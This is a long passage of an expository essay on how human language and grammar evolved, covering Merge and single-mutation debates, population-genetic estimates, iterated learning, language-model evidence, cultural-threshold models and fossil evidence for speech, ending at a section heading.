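Ljiljana Progovac looks for remnants of early grammar in modern languages. English speakers say "problem solved" and "me first", which join two parts without marking tense. Compounds such as "scarecrow" put a verb beside a noun. Progovac argues that speakers cannot freely nest clauses like "problem solved" inside one another. A grammar limited to pairs like these would let speakers express more than a list of words would, but only a finite number of things.

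The following table puts these proposals into one rough sequence, with mostly invented examples. None of the three linguists proposed exactly this sequence.

| Stage | Example | What listeners still have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | "Hyena!" | What about the hyena |
| Words in any order (Bickerton) | "Baby hyena take" | Who took whom |
| Two-part clauses (Progovac) | "Baby gone" | When it happened, and how |
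| Actor first (Jackendoff) | "Hyena take baby" | Which hyena, which baby and when |
| Phrases as units (Jackendoff) | "Big hill hyena take sister baby" | How the words within each phrase are related, and when |
| Full grammar | "The hyena from the big hill took my sister's baby" | Very little |

Later stages leave less to guesswork, so their speakers would have had an advantage even without an unlimited grammar.

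### Can there be half of Merge?

Martins and Boeckx argue that Merge need not have come from one mutation, even if it has no parts. They rely on a distinction drawn by the vision scientist David Marr among what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Merge describes what the mind computes. An operation that is simple at that level may need complicated machinery, with many genetic changes behind it. They note that half-bipedalism is also hard to imagine, which is no reason to attribute walking on two legs to a single mutation. They know of no case in which one mutation produced a new behaviour.

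They also outline how grammar could have appeared in two steps. External Merge, which joins separate items, might have come before internal Merge, which reuses an item from inside a structure, as in "what boys eat". They associate external Merge with nested links between words and internal Merge with crossing links, which require more memory. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the link from *dog* to *chased* lies inside the link from *cat* to *escaped*. In a Swiss German sentence that translates word for word roughly as "we Hans the house helped paint", the link from *Hans* to *helped* crosses the link from *house* to *paint*.

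Berwick and Chomsky (2019) point out in *All or nothing* that internal Merge also produces nested links, even in ordinary sentences such as "where are you going". They add that external Merge is Merge restricted to two separate items, and internal Merge is Merge restricted to cases where one item lies inside the other. Plain Merge is simpler than either, so they want strong reasons before accepting a history that starts with the restricted versions.

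They make the stronger argument about this particular route. But they concede that it is a fallacy to infer the number of evolutionary steps from the formal simplicity of a trait, and that many steps came before Merge. Their remaining argument is a preference for the simpler hypothesis, but the trait that is simplest to describe isn't necessarily the easiest to evolve. A brain that can join two words but lacks the memory to add a third would need a longer description than unlimited Merge, yet it might take far less evolution to produce.

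The contrast between finite and infinite also matters less than it seems, because natural selection can only act on the sentences people use, and those are finite. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that lung capacity limits the length of real sentences and working memory limits their complexity. A person who can follow two levels of nesting may do slightly better than one who can follow only one, which is a difference of degree. Defenders of Merge can reply that the rule was complete all along and only memory improved. But then Merge could have existed for a very long time without making much difference, so its appearance wouldn't explain a sudden rise in success.

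Merge also needs words to combine. Herbert Terrace, who ran the Nim project and doubts that apes can learn grammar, nevertheless rejects the single-mutation account. *A review of Robert C. Berwick and Noam Chomsky's Why Only Us* (Studdert-Kennedy and Terrace, 2017) mainly criticizes the book for neglecting the origin of words. If words came first and evolved slowly, at least one large part of language did not arrive with Merge.

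### The odds of one large mutation

Most new mutations disappear, even useful ones. The first carrier may die young or have no children for reasons unrelated to the mutation. Population geneticists have a standard way to calculate the chance that a mutation spreads to the whole population.

Suppose each copy of the ordinary gene leaves an average of one copy in the next generation, while each copy of the mutant gene leaves 1 + *s*. The number *s* is the mutant's advantage, so *s* = 0.01 means one per cent more surviving offspring. Let *P* be the chance that a single mutant copy eventually spreads through a large population. The mutation dies out only if the lines of descent from all its copies die out. With the usual assumption about random variation in family size (a Poisson distribution), this gives:

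1 − *P* = *e*^(−(1 + *s*)*P*)

When *s* is small, *P* is small too, and the right-hand side is approximately 1 − (1 + *s*)*P* + *P*²/2. Solving for *P* gives about 2*s*. A mutation with a one per cent advantage therefore has about a two per cent chance of spreading, and it would have to arise about 35 times to have an even chance of spreading at least once.

*Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the general result as 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring, so the chance falls if luck makes family sizes more unequal. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* checks the rule by simulation, with 200,000 trials for each value of *s*. The results follow 2*s* closely when *s* is small and drop below it as *s* grows, since no probability can exceed one.

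Once a mutation has occurred, the equation seems to favour a single large one. If Merge doubled the number of surviving offspring (*s* = 1), it would have about an 80 per cent chance of spreading. The equation doesn't cover how often mutations of each size occur, so in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), de Boer, Thompson and colleagues estimated that too. They granted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a window of about 100,000 years and an effective population of at most about 15,000.

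For an organism that is already well adapted, theory predicts that the sizes of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which large effects are drastically rarer than small ones. The share with an advantage of at least *s* is *e*^(−*αs*). Data from viruses suggested a value for *α* of between 37 and 53, and de Boer and colleagues chose 30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. Combined with the equation for *P*, their choice gives these approximate figures:

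| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading once it occurs | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 1 in 10 trillion |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is 40 times as likely to spread as one that increases it by one per cent, but it is trillions of times rarer. De Boer's team calculate the chance of spreading with a formula that makes more allowance for luck. It gives about half the values in the middle column when *s* is small, but this hardly affects the comparison.

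They then simulated improvements accumulating until the total advantage reached 1. A single step was almost never enough. Nearly every run included at least one fairly large step, with an advantage between 0.1 and 0.4, and the total number of steps was moderate. With their settings, a mutation that arises and spreads adds about 0.07 on average, so about 15 such mutations would bring the total to 1.

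Several mutations could have spread in the time available, contrary to what Berwick and Chomsky had argued, because mutations can spread simultaneously and the period was long enough even for weak ones. By the usual approximation, a mutation with a one per cent advantage takes about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 to 60,000 years, to spread from one copy to a whole population of 10,000.

These calculations are strong evidence against a single mutation with an enormous advantage, but weaker evidence against Merge arising from a single mutation. The virus data are few and may not apply to humans, and nobody has measured anything near the extreme end of the distribution. The simulation also counts improvements without estimating how long each takes to arise. Most importantly, the result depends on the size of the advantage. If Merge improved reproduction by only 10 per cent, one in 20 beneficial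 mutations would have at least that large an effect, and a single step would not be remarkable. A mutation with a modest advantage could have completed a system that many earlier mutations had built.

It also matters whether the first carrier benefits. Berwick and Chomsky think that Merge first improved private thought, so its carrier would gain at once. If the benefit came from conversation, the first carrier would have nobody to talk to. De Boer and colleagues found that a mutation is much less likely to spread in that case, even if it becomes very valuable once it is common. This would be a bigger problem for a large leap in grammar than for a small one, because a speaker who is slightly ahead of everyone else can still be understood.

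### Grammar that learners build

So far, both sides have treated the growth of grammar mainly as a matter of genes. But each generation also learns its language from the last and can change it. Children who grow up without a language provide the most direct evidence of this. Deaf children whose parents do not sign often invent gesture systems, known as homesign. Arnon and colleagues report that child homesigners in the United States, China, Turkey and Nicaragua consistently put the gesture for an object before the gesture for an action, as in "grape eat" rather than "eat grape". Their systems also have some hierarchical structure, which nobody taught the children.

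Nicaraguan Sign Language emerged in the 1980s, when homesigners came together for the first time and settled on a shared vocabulary. When they described a ball bouncing down a hill, they typically showed the bouncing and the descent in a single movement. Later groups of children, who learned from existing signers, typically used one sign for the bouncing and another for the descent. They could then recombine these parts to say, for example, that a ball rolled down or bounced up. They also began to use locations in space regularly to show that several signs referred to the same person or thing.

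The Nicaraguan children's biology did not change between these groups, so the new structure must have come from learning and communication. But the children had modern human brains, and some structure was present from the start. Homesigners' consistent order and hierarchy are evidence that humans are biologically prepared for parts of grammar, as Chomsky's followers would expect. The later innovations show that people can add other parts without new mutations.

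Iterated learning experiments reproduce the process on a small scale by passing material from one learner to the next, as in the memory game with meaningless sequences. Scientific American's *The Cultural Origins of Language* describes how Simon Kirby first did this with simulated learners, starting them with random strings. When a few strings happened to share a pattern, learners generalised it and passed on more structure than they had received. After many generations, the strings looked like a simple version of human language.

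In 2008 Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith reported a version with people, who learned nonsense names for coloured shapes in motion. In one experiment, the languages became easier to learn because more and more pictures shared a name, but this would make the languages almost useless for communication. When the researchers repeated the experiment but removed ambiguous names before passing the language on, the names developed separate parts for colour and motion. Compositionality seems to require pressure both to make a language easy to learn and to keep different messages distinct. The participants already spoke a language, so they may have imported the idea of meaningful parts. Kirby's simulated learners had no such experience, but he had built them to look for patterns.

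Repeated learning can also turn a weak preference into an almost universal rule. Suppose each generation has a five per cent chance of replacing an irregular word order with a regular one, and no later generation reverses the change. Then 64 per cent of such languages would be regular after 20 generations and 92 per cent after 50, even though each learner's preference would be barely noticeable. Arnon and colleagues describe more general models in which culture amplifies learners' biases this way, so genes don't need to encode strong ones. Similar grammars around the world are therefore not good evidence of a detailed grammar in the genes.

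### What language models can learn

Chomsky's classic argument for innate grammar is that children hear too little evidence to work out the rules. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", giving "is the dog that is barking hungry?" A child who had heard only short sentences might guess that the first "is" moves. Children very rarely make this mistake, and Chomsky concluded that they expect rules to depend on phrases, not on the position of words in a sentence.

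Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a test of what can be learned without such an expectation. They begin with random settings and learn by predicting words in text. Nobody builds Merge into them, yet large models write long, complicated sentences with very few grammatical errors. This shows that a general learner can acquire most of what speakers do with grammar from text.

The main objection is that language models learn from far more words than a child hears. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, while a child hears fewer than about 100 million words by the age of 13. A learner with more than 100,000 times as much evidence may not need innate help that a child needs. For this reason, researchers in the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, train models on 100 million words or fewer. On a test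 of whether models prefer sentences such as "the cats sleep" to "the cats sleeps", the best entry in the first round did about as well as a far larger model trained on trillions of words. But its developers had trained it on the same text many times over. The organisers limited entries in the 2025 round to ten passes through the text.

A model can also score well on common patterns without having learned the right rule. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained models on speech addressed to children and tested them on questions like the one about the barking dog. The models tended to generalise by word position, as Chomsky's argument predicts for a learner without the right expectation. These were small models that learned from transcripts alone, while children also see what people are talking about and have reasons to communicate. Still, this result is more relevant to innate grammar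 than a chatbot's fluency is.

Researchers have also tested whether language models learn human languages more easily than languages no human could learn. Chomsky has claimed that they learn both equally well and so reveal nothing about people. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained small models on English and on distorted versions of it, including some with shuffled words and some with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned real English more efficiently. Two studies from 2025 extended the test to other languages, with different results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested 12 languages and found that a small model could largely, though not perfectly, distinguish real languages from their impossible counterparts, and that its biases were weaker than people's. Imry Ziv and colleagues used a wider range of distortions and found that in most cases the model learned the real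 and the impossible language about equally easily.

The evidence from models therefore weakens the claim that grammar can't be learned without innate rules, but it doesn't show that children learn as models do. It also doesn't show how grammar arose, because the models learn from sentences written by people who already had it. Models have the further advantage of a design that gives them access to the exact order of thousands of words at once. This is an extreme form of the memory that Jon-And, Lind and Jonsson think other animals lack. If they are right, the decisive biological change might have been in general memory, and grammar might have followed through learning.

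### Several capacities with separate histories

Arnon and colleagues offer a framework in which genes, individual learning and culture all contribute to language. They examine three of the capacities behind it: learning new sounds, organising signals into a system, and wanting to share information. Songbirds are closer to humans than apes are in learning new sounds, and other primates rarely show a desire to share information.

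An animal may also have a capacity that doesn't show because it lacks another one. Baboons do not normally copy one another's signals. But when researchers rewarded baboons for reproducing visual patterns, and gave each animal the patterns that the previous one had produced, the patterns became more systematic over time. Once rewards gave them a reason to copy, the baboons could support some of the process that structures human language. Humans and songbirds seem to find copying rewarding in itself, so one change that helped make language possible may have been in motivation rather than grammar.

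Arnon and colleagues suggest that a process similar to domestication could have caused such a change in humans by favouring people who were less aggressive and more cooperative. Their animal example is the Bengalese finch, a domesticated bird that is calmer than its wild relative and sings more complex songs. This example is only suggestive, because the songs do not combine meanings and breeders controlled the birds' lives.

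The framework is hard to refute as a whole because it allows many capacities to have appeared in many different orders. Its more specific claim is that genes and culture reinforce each other. People who are good at learning language can sustain a more complex one, and a more complex language increases the advantage of learning it well. Larger communities may strengthen this feedback, since artificial languages in laboratory experiments become systematic faster and more reliably in larger groups. Language could then have developed faster and faster without any single mutation for grammar, even though some of the capacities behind it were millions of years old.

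## Can a small gain in ability bring a sudden gain in advantage?

Grammar could have developed in many small steps and still brought a sudden rise in success if the benefit of linguistic ability climbs steeply at some point. Most of the evidence that such a climb is possible comes from mathematical models. Some deal with words and grammar, and others with how much knowledge a group can keep from one generation to the next, which matters because Zhu credits language with making cumulative culture possible.

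### Steep curves and critical points

An example with invented numbers shows two ways a small improvement can have a large effect. Suppose a band of hominins knows *K* techniques. Each generation passes on a share *f* of them, called the band's transmission fidelity, and adds one new technique, so the next generation knows *fK* + 1. Knowledge stops growing when the band forgets one technique per generation, which happens at *K* = 1/(1 − *f*). A band with a fidelity of 0.90 settles at 10 techniques, and one with 0.96 settles at 25.

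This curve is steep. A rise of less than 7 per cent in fidelity raises knowledge by 150 per cent. But at every fidelity below 1, the band's knowledge settles at some level, so there is no threshold in that range where the band begins to behave differently.

Suppose that old techniques help people invent new ones. Someone who can make cord and sharpen stone might think of tying a stone point to a spear. If each technique yields 0.05 new ones per generation, in addition to the one that people invent anyway, the next generation knows *fK* + 0.05*K* + 1 techniques. The number of techniques settles at 1/(0.95 − *f*) if *f* is below 0.95.

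| Fidelity | Techniques without feedback | Techniques with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.94 | 17 | 100 |
| 0.96 | 25 | Never settles, grows by about 1% a generation |
| 0.98 | 50 | Never settles, grows by about 3% a generation |

With feedback, the kind of outcome changes at a fidelity of 0.95, which is called a critical point. Knowledge keeps growing only above this point, where the band's old techniques yield more than it forgets, and otherwise levels off, though the people on either side may be almost identical.

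Real knowledge cannot grow forever, because people have limited memories and limited time to learn. If a band could hold at most 10,000 techniques, a graph of its final knowledge would climb very steeply near 0.95 and then flatten. With only a few observations, this curve would be hard to tell from one that was merely steep.

More invention can also take knowledge past the critical point. If fidelity stayed at 0.90 but each technique yielded 0.11 new ones, knowledge would again grow by about 1 per cent a generation. Language might improve both copying and invention, but so might patience, larger groups or a better memory.

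### How faithful does copying have to be?

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, found a critical point in a simpler problem, the survival of a single skill. In their model, each young animal gets *n* chances to learn the skill, each from a different adult picked at random. If the adult has the skill, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. When a share *x* of the adults has the skill, the share in the next generation is:

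1 − (1 − *px*)^*n*

While the skill is rare, this is roughly *npx*, so the skill spreads only if *np* is greater than 1, meaning that each adult who has it passes it on to more than one learner on average. It can't spread among animals that each learn from a single teacher, because copying is never perfect. Even if everyone started with the skill and 90 per cent of attempts to copy it succeeded, only 12 per cent of the population would still have it after 20 generations.

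With two teachers, the critical point is a success rate, *p*, of 0.5. According to the formula, a rate of 0.51 keeps the skill alive in 8 per cent of a very large population, a rate of 0.6 in 56 per cent and a rate of 0.7 in 82 per cent. The share rises quickly but without a jump. In small groups the change is more dramatic, because a run of bad luck can wipe out a rare skill. For groups of a given size, Enquist and colleagues found that a small rise in *p* could turn short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones. They suggest this may help explain why humans have so much more culture than other animals.

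Under this condition, a species could also cross the threshold without copying any better. At a success rate of 0.4, a skill dies out among animals with two teachers each but survives among animals with three. A species that became more tolerant of curious youngsters could gain as much as one that became better at imitation. Language could help in either way, because a hunter can explain a trap to people who were not there when he set it. But the model does not include language, and it treats all improvements in learning alike.

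Keeping a skill is also only part of cumulative culture, since people have to improve and combine skills as well. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group that starts with two out of ten possible basic traits. At each of 5,000 steps, the group does one of the following:

1. It invents another of the basic traits.
2. It combines two traits into a new one.
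3. It modifies a trait it already has.
4. It loses a trait, usually one of the less useful ones.

Lewis and Laland varied the probability of each event. The rate of loss most affected whether complex culture built up. Combination and modification had less effect, and the invention of basic traits had very little. They conclude that small changes in fidelity can lead to cumulative culture.

Part of this threshold follows from arithmetic. Every event either adds a trait or removes one, so if nothing else limited additions, a group in which losses made up 40 per cent of events would gain about 1,000 traits over 5,000 steps. If losses made up 60 per cent, the group would keep running out of traits. The simulation also doesn't model copying directly, but uses the rate of loss to represent fidelity, because traits last much longer when learners copy them well. Lewis and Laland therefore show that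 a group that loses traits less often can accumulate more of them, but they assume that faithful copying reduces these losses.

Other researchers doubt that fidelity is enough. *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems* uses a different kind of evolutionary model and finds that high fidelity alone does not make culture stable. *Beyond social learning* (2021) argues that cumulative culture depends just as much on the mental flexibility to innovate. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that teaching or language makes accumulation more likely in laboratory experiments, but larger groups have a similar effect.

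### When grammar beats separate signals

Models of language itself contain a different kind of threshold. In *Survival of the clearest*, a commentary on the work of the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, Pinker (2000) explains that if an animal uses a separate sound for every meaning, listeners soon confuse the sounds. Making words out of several sounds solves this problem. Twenty sounds can carry only 20 meanings if each is used alone, but they can form 8,000 different strings of three.

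A second problem is that learners have to hear a word often enough to remember it. Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000), in *The evolution of syntactic communication*, treated words rather like infections, which persist only if each carrier passes them on to more than one other person. This limits vocabulary size, because learners hear each word less often when there are more words.

Grammar relaxes the limit. Suppose people want to talk about 20 objects and 20 actions in every combination, such as "lion sleeps" and "zebra runs". They need 400 separate signals without grammar, but only 40 words (20 nouns and 20 verbs) with it.

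An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps a learner. Suppose a child witnesses 2,000 conversations about these events, all equally common, and has a 10 per cent chance of learning a signal each time someone uses it correctly. Each of the 400 separate signals comes up about 5 times, so *np* is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This fails the condition *np* > 1, and the signals die out. Each noun or verb comes up about 100 times, so *np* is 10 and the words survive easily. With this amount of conversation, people could keep fewer than 200 separate signals, but they could keep nearly 200 nouns and nearly 200 verbs, enough for almost 40,000 messages.

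Grammar loses its advantage when there is little to say. In *Language's place in nature*, Stumpf gives the example of two animals that can each run or sleep. A language without grammar needs four signals for the four possible events, and a language with grammar also needs four words. Grammar takes more effort, because each message has two parts and listeners have to know how they fit together. Nowak and colleagues concluded that natural selection favours grammar only when the number of messages worth sending exceeds a threshold, and suggested this might be why only humans evolved it.

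The comparison also depends on how many combinations matter. If people cared about only 40 of the 400, they would need 40 signals without grammar and 40 words with it. A species that deals with many objects and actions might therefore still gain nothing from grammar if most combinations were irrelevant to it.

This threshold is weaker support for a sudden takeoff than it might seem. It marks the number of messages above which grammar does more good than harm. The net benefit is zero at that number and small just above it, so a species that slowly found more to talk about would face gradually increasing pressure to evolve grammar. The model explains why grammar might be absent below the threshold, but it does not predict a leap in success above it.

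The threshold also applies only if natural selection has to favour grammar directly. Kirby argues in *Learning, Bottlenecks and Infinity* that repeated learning is enough to produce grammar. If people who already had words got grammar this way, it could have appeared before it helped them survive.

### Jumps that do not easily reverse

A naming game is a simulation in which agents try to agree on a word without anyone in charge. In *Computational approach to the emergence and evolution of language*, Lipowski and Lipowska (2008) added births, deaths and heredity to this game. Their agents live on a 60-by-60 grid and talk about a single object. When a hearer recognises a word, both agents give it more weight. When the hearer does not, the speaker gives it less weight and the hearer adds it to its memory.

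Agents differ in how strongly they adjust, which Lipowski and Lipowska call learning ability. Children usually inherit their parent's ability, and agents with strong attachments to words live longer. A number between 0 and 1 sets how often agents talk compared with how often they face death or reproduction.

When agents talked rarely, only small clusters shared a word and learning ability stayed low. The researchers raised the frequency of talk from one run to the next, and little changed until the frequency reached about 0.23. Then nearly the whole population adopted one word, and average learning ability rose sharply. When the researchers lowered the frequency again, the common word survived until about 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.23, two populations under the same conditions may therefore differ in whether they have a common word, a dependence on history that physicists call hysteresis.

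The jump comes from a feedback loop between learning and heredity. An agent whose neighbours all use different words gains little from learning fast. When neighbours share a word, a fast learner picks it up sooner and lives longer, so fast learners multiply and the word spreads further. When Lipowski and Lipowska held learning ability fixed, agreement still emerged as talk became more frequent, but much more smoothly and without hysteresis.

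The outcome also depended on the starting point. In one test, 100 very able learners who shared a word started among 3,500 mediocre ones. If the mediocre learners already used the same word, high ability took over the population. If they began with random words, the able minority did not establish a common language, and the population ended up with many words and much lower ability.

This is the clearest example of a sudden jump among these models, but it was ability itself that jumped, as the researchers smoothly changed how often the agents talked. The result doesn't show a smooth gain in ability bringing an abrupt gain in success. When the researchers let the frequency of talk rise steadily during one run, which they consider more realistic, learning ability rose in several quick steps with plateaus in between, instead of a single jump. The agents have one object to name and no grammar,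 so the result concerns agreement on words, which is only one component of language.

Changing who talks to whom can move or remove such thresholds. In *Automata networks for memory loss effects in the formation of linguistic conventions*, Vera and Goles (2015) gave agents a tendency to forget words. Agents who heard 12 neighbours reached complete agreement as long as they forgot less than about 43 per cent of their spare words at a time. The limit was about 25 per cent with 24 neighbours and about 17 per cent with 40. With only 4 neighbours, agents agreed at every level short of total forgetting, so there was no threshold below that.

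Vera, Urbina and Palma (2020) found a similar result for ambiguity in *Phase transitions in a decentralized graph-based approach to human language*. When any of the model's 100 agents could talk to any other, a moderate increase in speakers' preference for ambiguous words made full vocabularies collapse suddenly into a single word for everything. When the agents stood in a ring and talked only to those nearby, the distinct stages tended to disappear. Early humans' patterns of contact fell somewhere between these two, and nobody knows which pattern the model should use to represent them.

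### Why the first steps may not pay

An ability that is very useful once it is common may be of no use to the first individual who has it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson applied this argument to culture in their 1996 paper *Why Culture Is Common, but Cultural Evolution Is Rare*. Accurate copying is valuable in a group that has built up skills too complex for anyone to invent alone, but where no such skills exist, a good copier can learn only what it could have worked out for itself. If accurate copying also requires a larger brain or a longer childhood, natural selection will tend to remove it.

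In the band with a fidelity of 0.90 and no feedback, suppose each technique is worth one unit of benefit and the brain needed for copying reduces the total by three. An ape that never copies knows only the technique it invents, so it scores 1. The first copier has a 90 per cent chance of learning its parent's one technique, and it invents another. It therefore knows 1.9 techniques on average and scores −1.1 after subtracting three for its brain. In a band of established copiers, everyone knows 10 techniques and scores 7, while an ape that never copies still scores 1. Whichever way of life is established, a few individuals who try the other will do worse than the rest of the band.

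Biologists call this a fitness valley, because a lineage has to pass through a stage of lower success to reach one of higher success. The valley in the example is fairly narrow. If copying ran in one family, the fourth generation of copiers would know about 4.1 techniques and score slightly more than an ape that never copies, but the first three generations would have to survive at a disadvantage. If the copying brain lowered the score by less than 0.9 units, even the first copier would gain, and there would be no valley.

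*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* reports a similar dependence on the starting point in computer simulations of brain size, group size and learning. If most individuals already learned from others, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of transmission exceeded 85 per cent. If most individuals began by learning alone, which the researchers consider more plausible, the threshold rose to nearly 100 per cent. They say they may have exaggerated the effect by "stacking the deck" against social learning.

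Boyd and Richerson suggested that the capacity to copy might first have evolved for another reason, such as predicting what companions would do. A species could then have crossed the valley without selection for culture. Good individual learners may also have been necessary. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that accurate copying evolves when learning takes little effort, traits are complex and individuals also learn a lot on their own, since someone has to find out what is worth copying.

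A fitness valley helps explain why a useful ability might be rare and why change might be rapid on the far side. Once copiers are common enough to gain from copying, their success and numbers reinforce each other. But the argument is about copying in general, and chimpanzees that learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers are already partway into the valley, if there is one. Language faces a related difficulty, since the first speaker has no one to talk to, and others may distrust words that take little effort to say.

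### A pass between two valleys

In the preprint *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) combine the problems of communication and cooperation in what they call the language threshold. Their subject is the Great Filter, a hypothetical obstacle that would explain why astronomers see no signs of civilisations elsewhere. They propose that the two main obstacles are the origin of the genetic code and the origin of language. Each requires a code and something to interpret it, and the code and interpreter are useless without each other. For example, a word means nothing to listeners until they learn it, which they can't do if nobody uses it.

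The Stag Hunt is a standard game theory model of cooperation. Hunters who go after a stag together do well, a hunter who goes after hares gets a smaller but certain meal, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If, for illustration, these outcomes are worth 4, 3 and 0, hunting stag is the better choice only when more than three quarters of the others do the same. Below that share, hunters switch to hares until nobody hunts stag, and above it everyone eventually joins the stag hunt.

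Communication can shift this tipping point. Suppose hunters can warn one another when they are not coming, so an abandoned stag hunter still has time to catch something worth 2. Hunting stag is then the better choice once more than half of the others do it. Cooperation in turn gives people something to talk about and a reason to be understood. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that language and cooperation reinforce each other, so that either both become established or both collapse.

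They describe the tipping point of the combined system as a saddle, a shape like a mountain pass at the lowest point of a ridge between two valleys. A ball rolling along the ridge moves towards the pass, but a slight push to either side sends it down into a valley. On this picture, species whose signals become steadily more language-like may approach the tipping point and then slip back, which would fit the partial abilities of birds and whales.

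Much of this is openly conjecture. The Stag Hunt is known to have two stable outcomes, but Prokopenko and colleagues hypothesise that the origin of language had the same structure, that its combined dynamics contain a saddle, and that such saddles form the Great Filter. They say that they did not intend their analysis as a detailed simulation of how language evolved. They give no measured payoffs for early humans and no estimate of how likely a species is to cross such a saddle. They also acknowledge that generalising from the single known history of life may make human peculiarities look like universal laws.

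Their explanation of the difficulty also has a gap. They argue that a species is unlikely to follow the routes leading into the saddle because those routes occupy only a narrow part of the possible states. But in a system with two stable outcomes, those routes form the boundary between the two valleys. A population has to cross that boundary, and it can do so at any point. The difficulty depends on how far away the population starts and how strongly chance and changing conditions push it, and the narrowness of the routes is by itself little guide to either.

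Their definition of the threshold creates another problem for using it to explain human success. It requires a shared system of symbols that can support open-ended communication and the accumulation of knowledge across generations. Any species that meets this definition already has the means for cumulative culture, so crossing the threshold is not evidence that language alone supplied them. Their proposed test is whether human languages belong to a special class of nearly optimal codes and animal signals do not. The efficient patterns in house finch song suggest that researchers would have to define this class carefully before the test would be informative.

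### Numbers that nobody has measured

The models show that a gradual change can have an abrupt effect, usually because of feedback. Whether human evolution went through such a change remains unknown, because the position of each threshold depends on quantities that researchers have mostly had to guess. In the invented band, for example, the critical fidelity is 0.95 if each technique yields 0.05 new ones per generation, but it would be 0.98 if the yield were 0.02 and 0.90 if the yield were 0.10. Nobody has measured this yield in any population.

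Fidelity has been only slightly easier to measure. Enquist and colleagues cite an error rate of 15 to 25 per cent per generation for birdsong, one of the most faithfully copied animal behaviours, even after young birds have heard several tutors many times. They consider a fidelity of 0.9 rare even in humans, although a long apprenticeship may bring some skills close to perfection. These figures cannot be compared directly with the thresholds in the models, because fidelity in one model is the chance that a single lesson succeeds, while in another it is the share of a group's knowledge that survives a generation. The two measures can differ because several unreliable lessons can together pass on a tradition very reliably.

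Takeoff can still be slow past a critical point. Suppose two of the invented bands start with no techniques, one with a fidelity of 0.94 and the other with 0.96, so only the second is past the critical point. After 70 generations, or about 1,750 years, the first band knows about 50 techniques and the second about 100. After 500 generations, or 12,500 years, the first knows 99 and the second more than 14,000. A band only just past the critical point, at 0.951, would need about 68,000 years to know as many, which is longer than the 50,000 years that Zhu allows between modern behaviour and farming.

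## When did language appear, and did anything change suddenly?

If language set off a takeoff, even a slow one, people's lives should have changed visibly at some point after it appeared. The difficulty is that nobody knows when it appeared, because speech leaves no direct trace. Writing is little more than 5,000 years old. Before that, words vanished as people spoke them, and the tongue, larynx and brain decay soon after death. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, and each kind can settle only part of the question:

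- The bones of the skull, neck and ear give some idea of which sounds a hominin could make and hear. They reveal nothing about grammar, and a full language can also consist of signs.
- Ancient DNA shows which genetic changes modern humans share with Neanderthals, but few genes have a known connection with language.
- If every living population has a trait, their last common ancestors probably had it too. The date when populations separated is therefore a latest date for the trait.
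- Artefacts show what people could make and teach one another. They help to date language only if making them required it.

### Throats and ears

In 1971 Philip Lieberman and Edmund Crelin reconstructed the vocal tract of a Neanderthal from La Chapelle-aux-Saints in France and used a computer to simulate the sounds it could make. According to *Evolution of the human tongue and emergence of speech biomechanics*, the simulated vowels covered a wider range than chimpanzee calls but, like those of human infants, did not include *a*, *i* and *u*, roughly the vowels of "father", "see" and "too".

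Supporters of this result blamed the position of the larynx, which sits lower in modern adults. But *The cost of language* points out that women and children today have a larynx about as high as a Neanderthal's and talk without difficulty. Roaring deer also have a low larynx, which may serve only to make them sound bigger.

Louis-Jean Boë's team later calculated that Neanderthals could have made the full human range of vowels. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* rejects this, because the team's method preserves the tongue shapes of living adults and would give any vocal tract a full human range. Other models still give Neanderthals a smaller range. A smaller range would have mattered little for language, since three vowels and eight consonants make 24 simple syllables and more than 13,000 three-syllable words.

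The hyoid, a small bone that anchors the tongue, looks modern in Neanderthals but ape-like in *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived more than three million years ago. *Rethinking Hominin Air Sac Loss in Light of Phylogenetically Meaningful Evidence* reports only five known hyoids from extinct hominins. None is from *Homo erectus*, because the one specimen researchers had assigned to that species turned out to be part of a neck vertebra. The bone therefore changed at an unknown time within a gap of more than two million years.

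Ear anatomy seemed to offer better evidence. In 2021 Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues scanned the skulls of five Neanderthals and modelled how well their ears transmitted sound at different frequencies. The range of frequencies they transmitted well was about as wide as in living people, and wider than in hominins from the Sima de los Huesos in Spain, who lived about 430,000 years ago and were close to the ancestors of Neanderthals. The extra range was at high frequencies, where consonants such as *s* and *t* are audible, so the team argued that Neanderthals had evolved hearing suited to complex speech.

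*Auditory thresholds compatible with optimal speech reception* used lasers and computer models to measure how the ears of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos transmit sound. It found that the apes' ears transmitted speech frequencies better than human ears, which is a serious problem for this argument. If so, the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could already hear speech well, and the later changes in hominin ears may be a side effect of larger brains. The Neanderthal result is still compatible with speech, but ears suited to speech are poor evidence that Neanderthals spoke.

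Casts of the inside of fossil skulls show the outline of the brain's surface, but according to *The Emergence of Language in the Hominin Lineage*, researchers cannot properly infer speech from the brain alone.

### The rise and fall of a language gene

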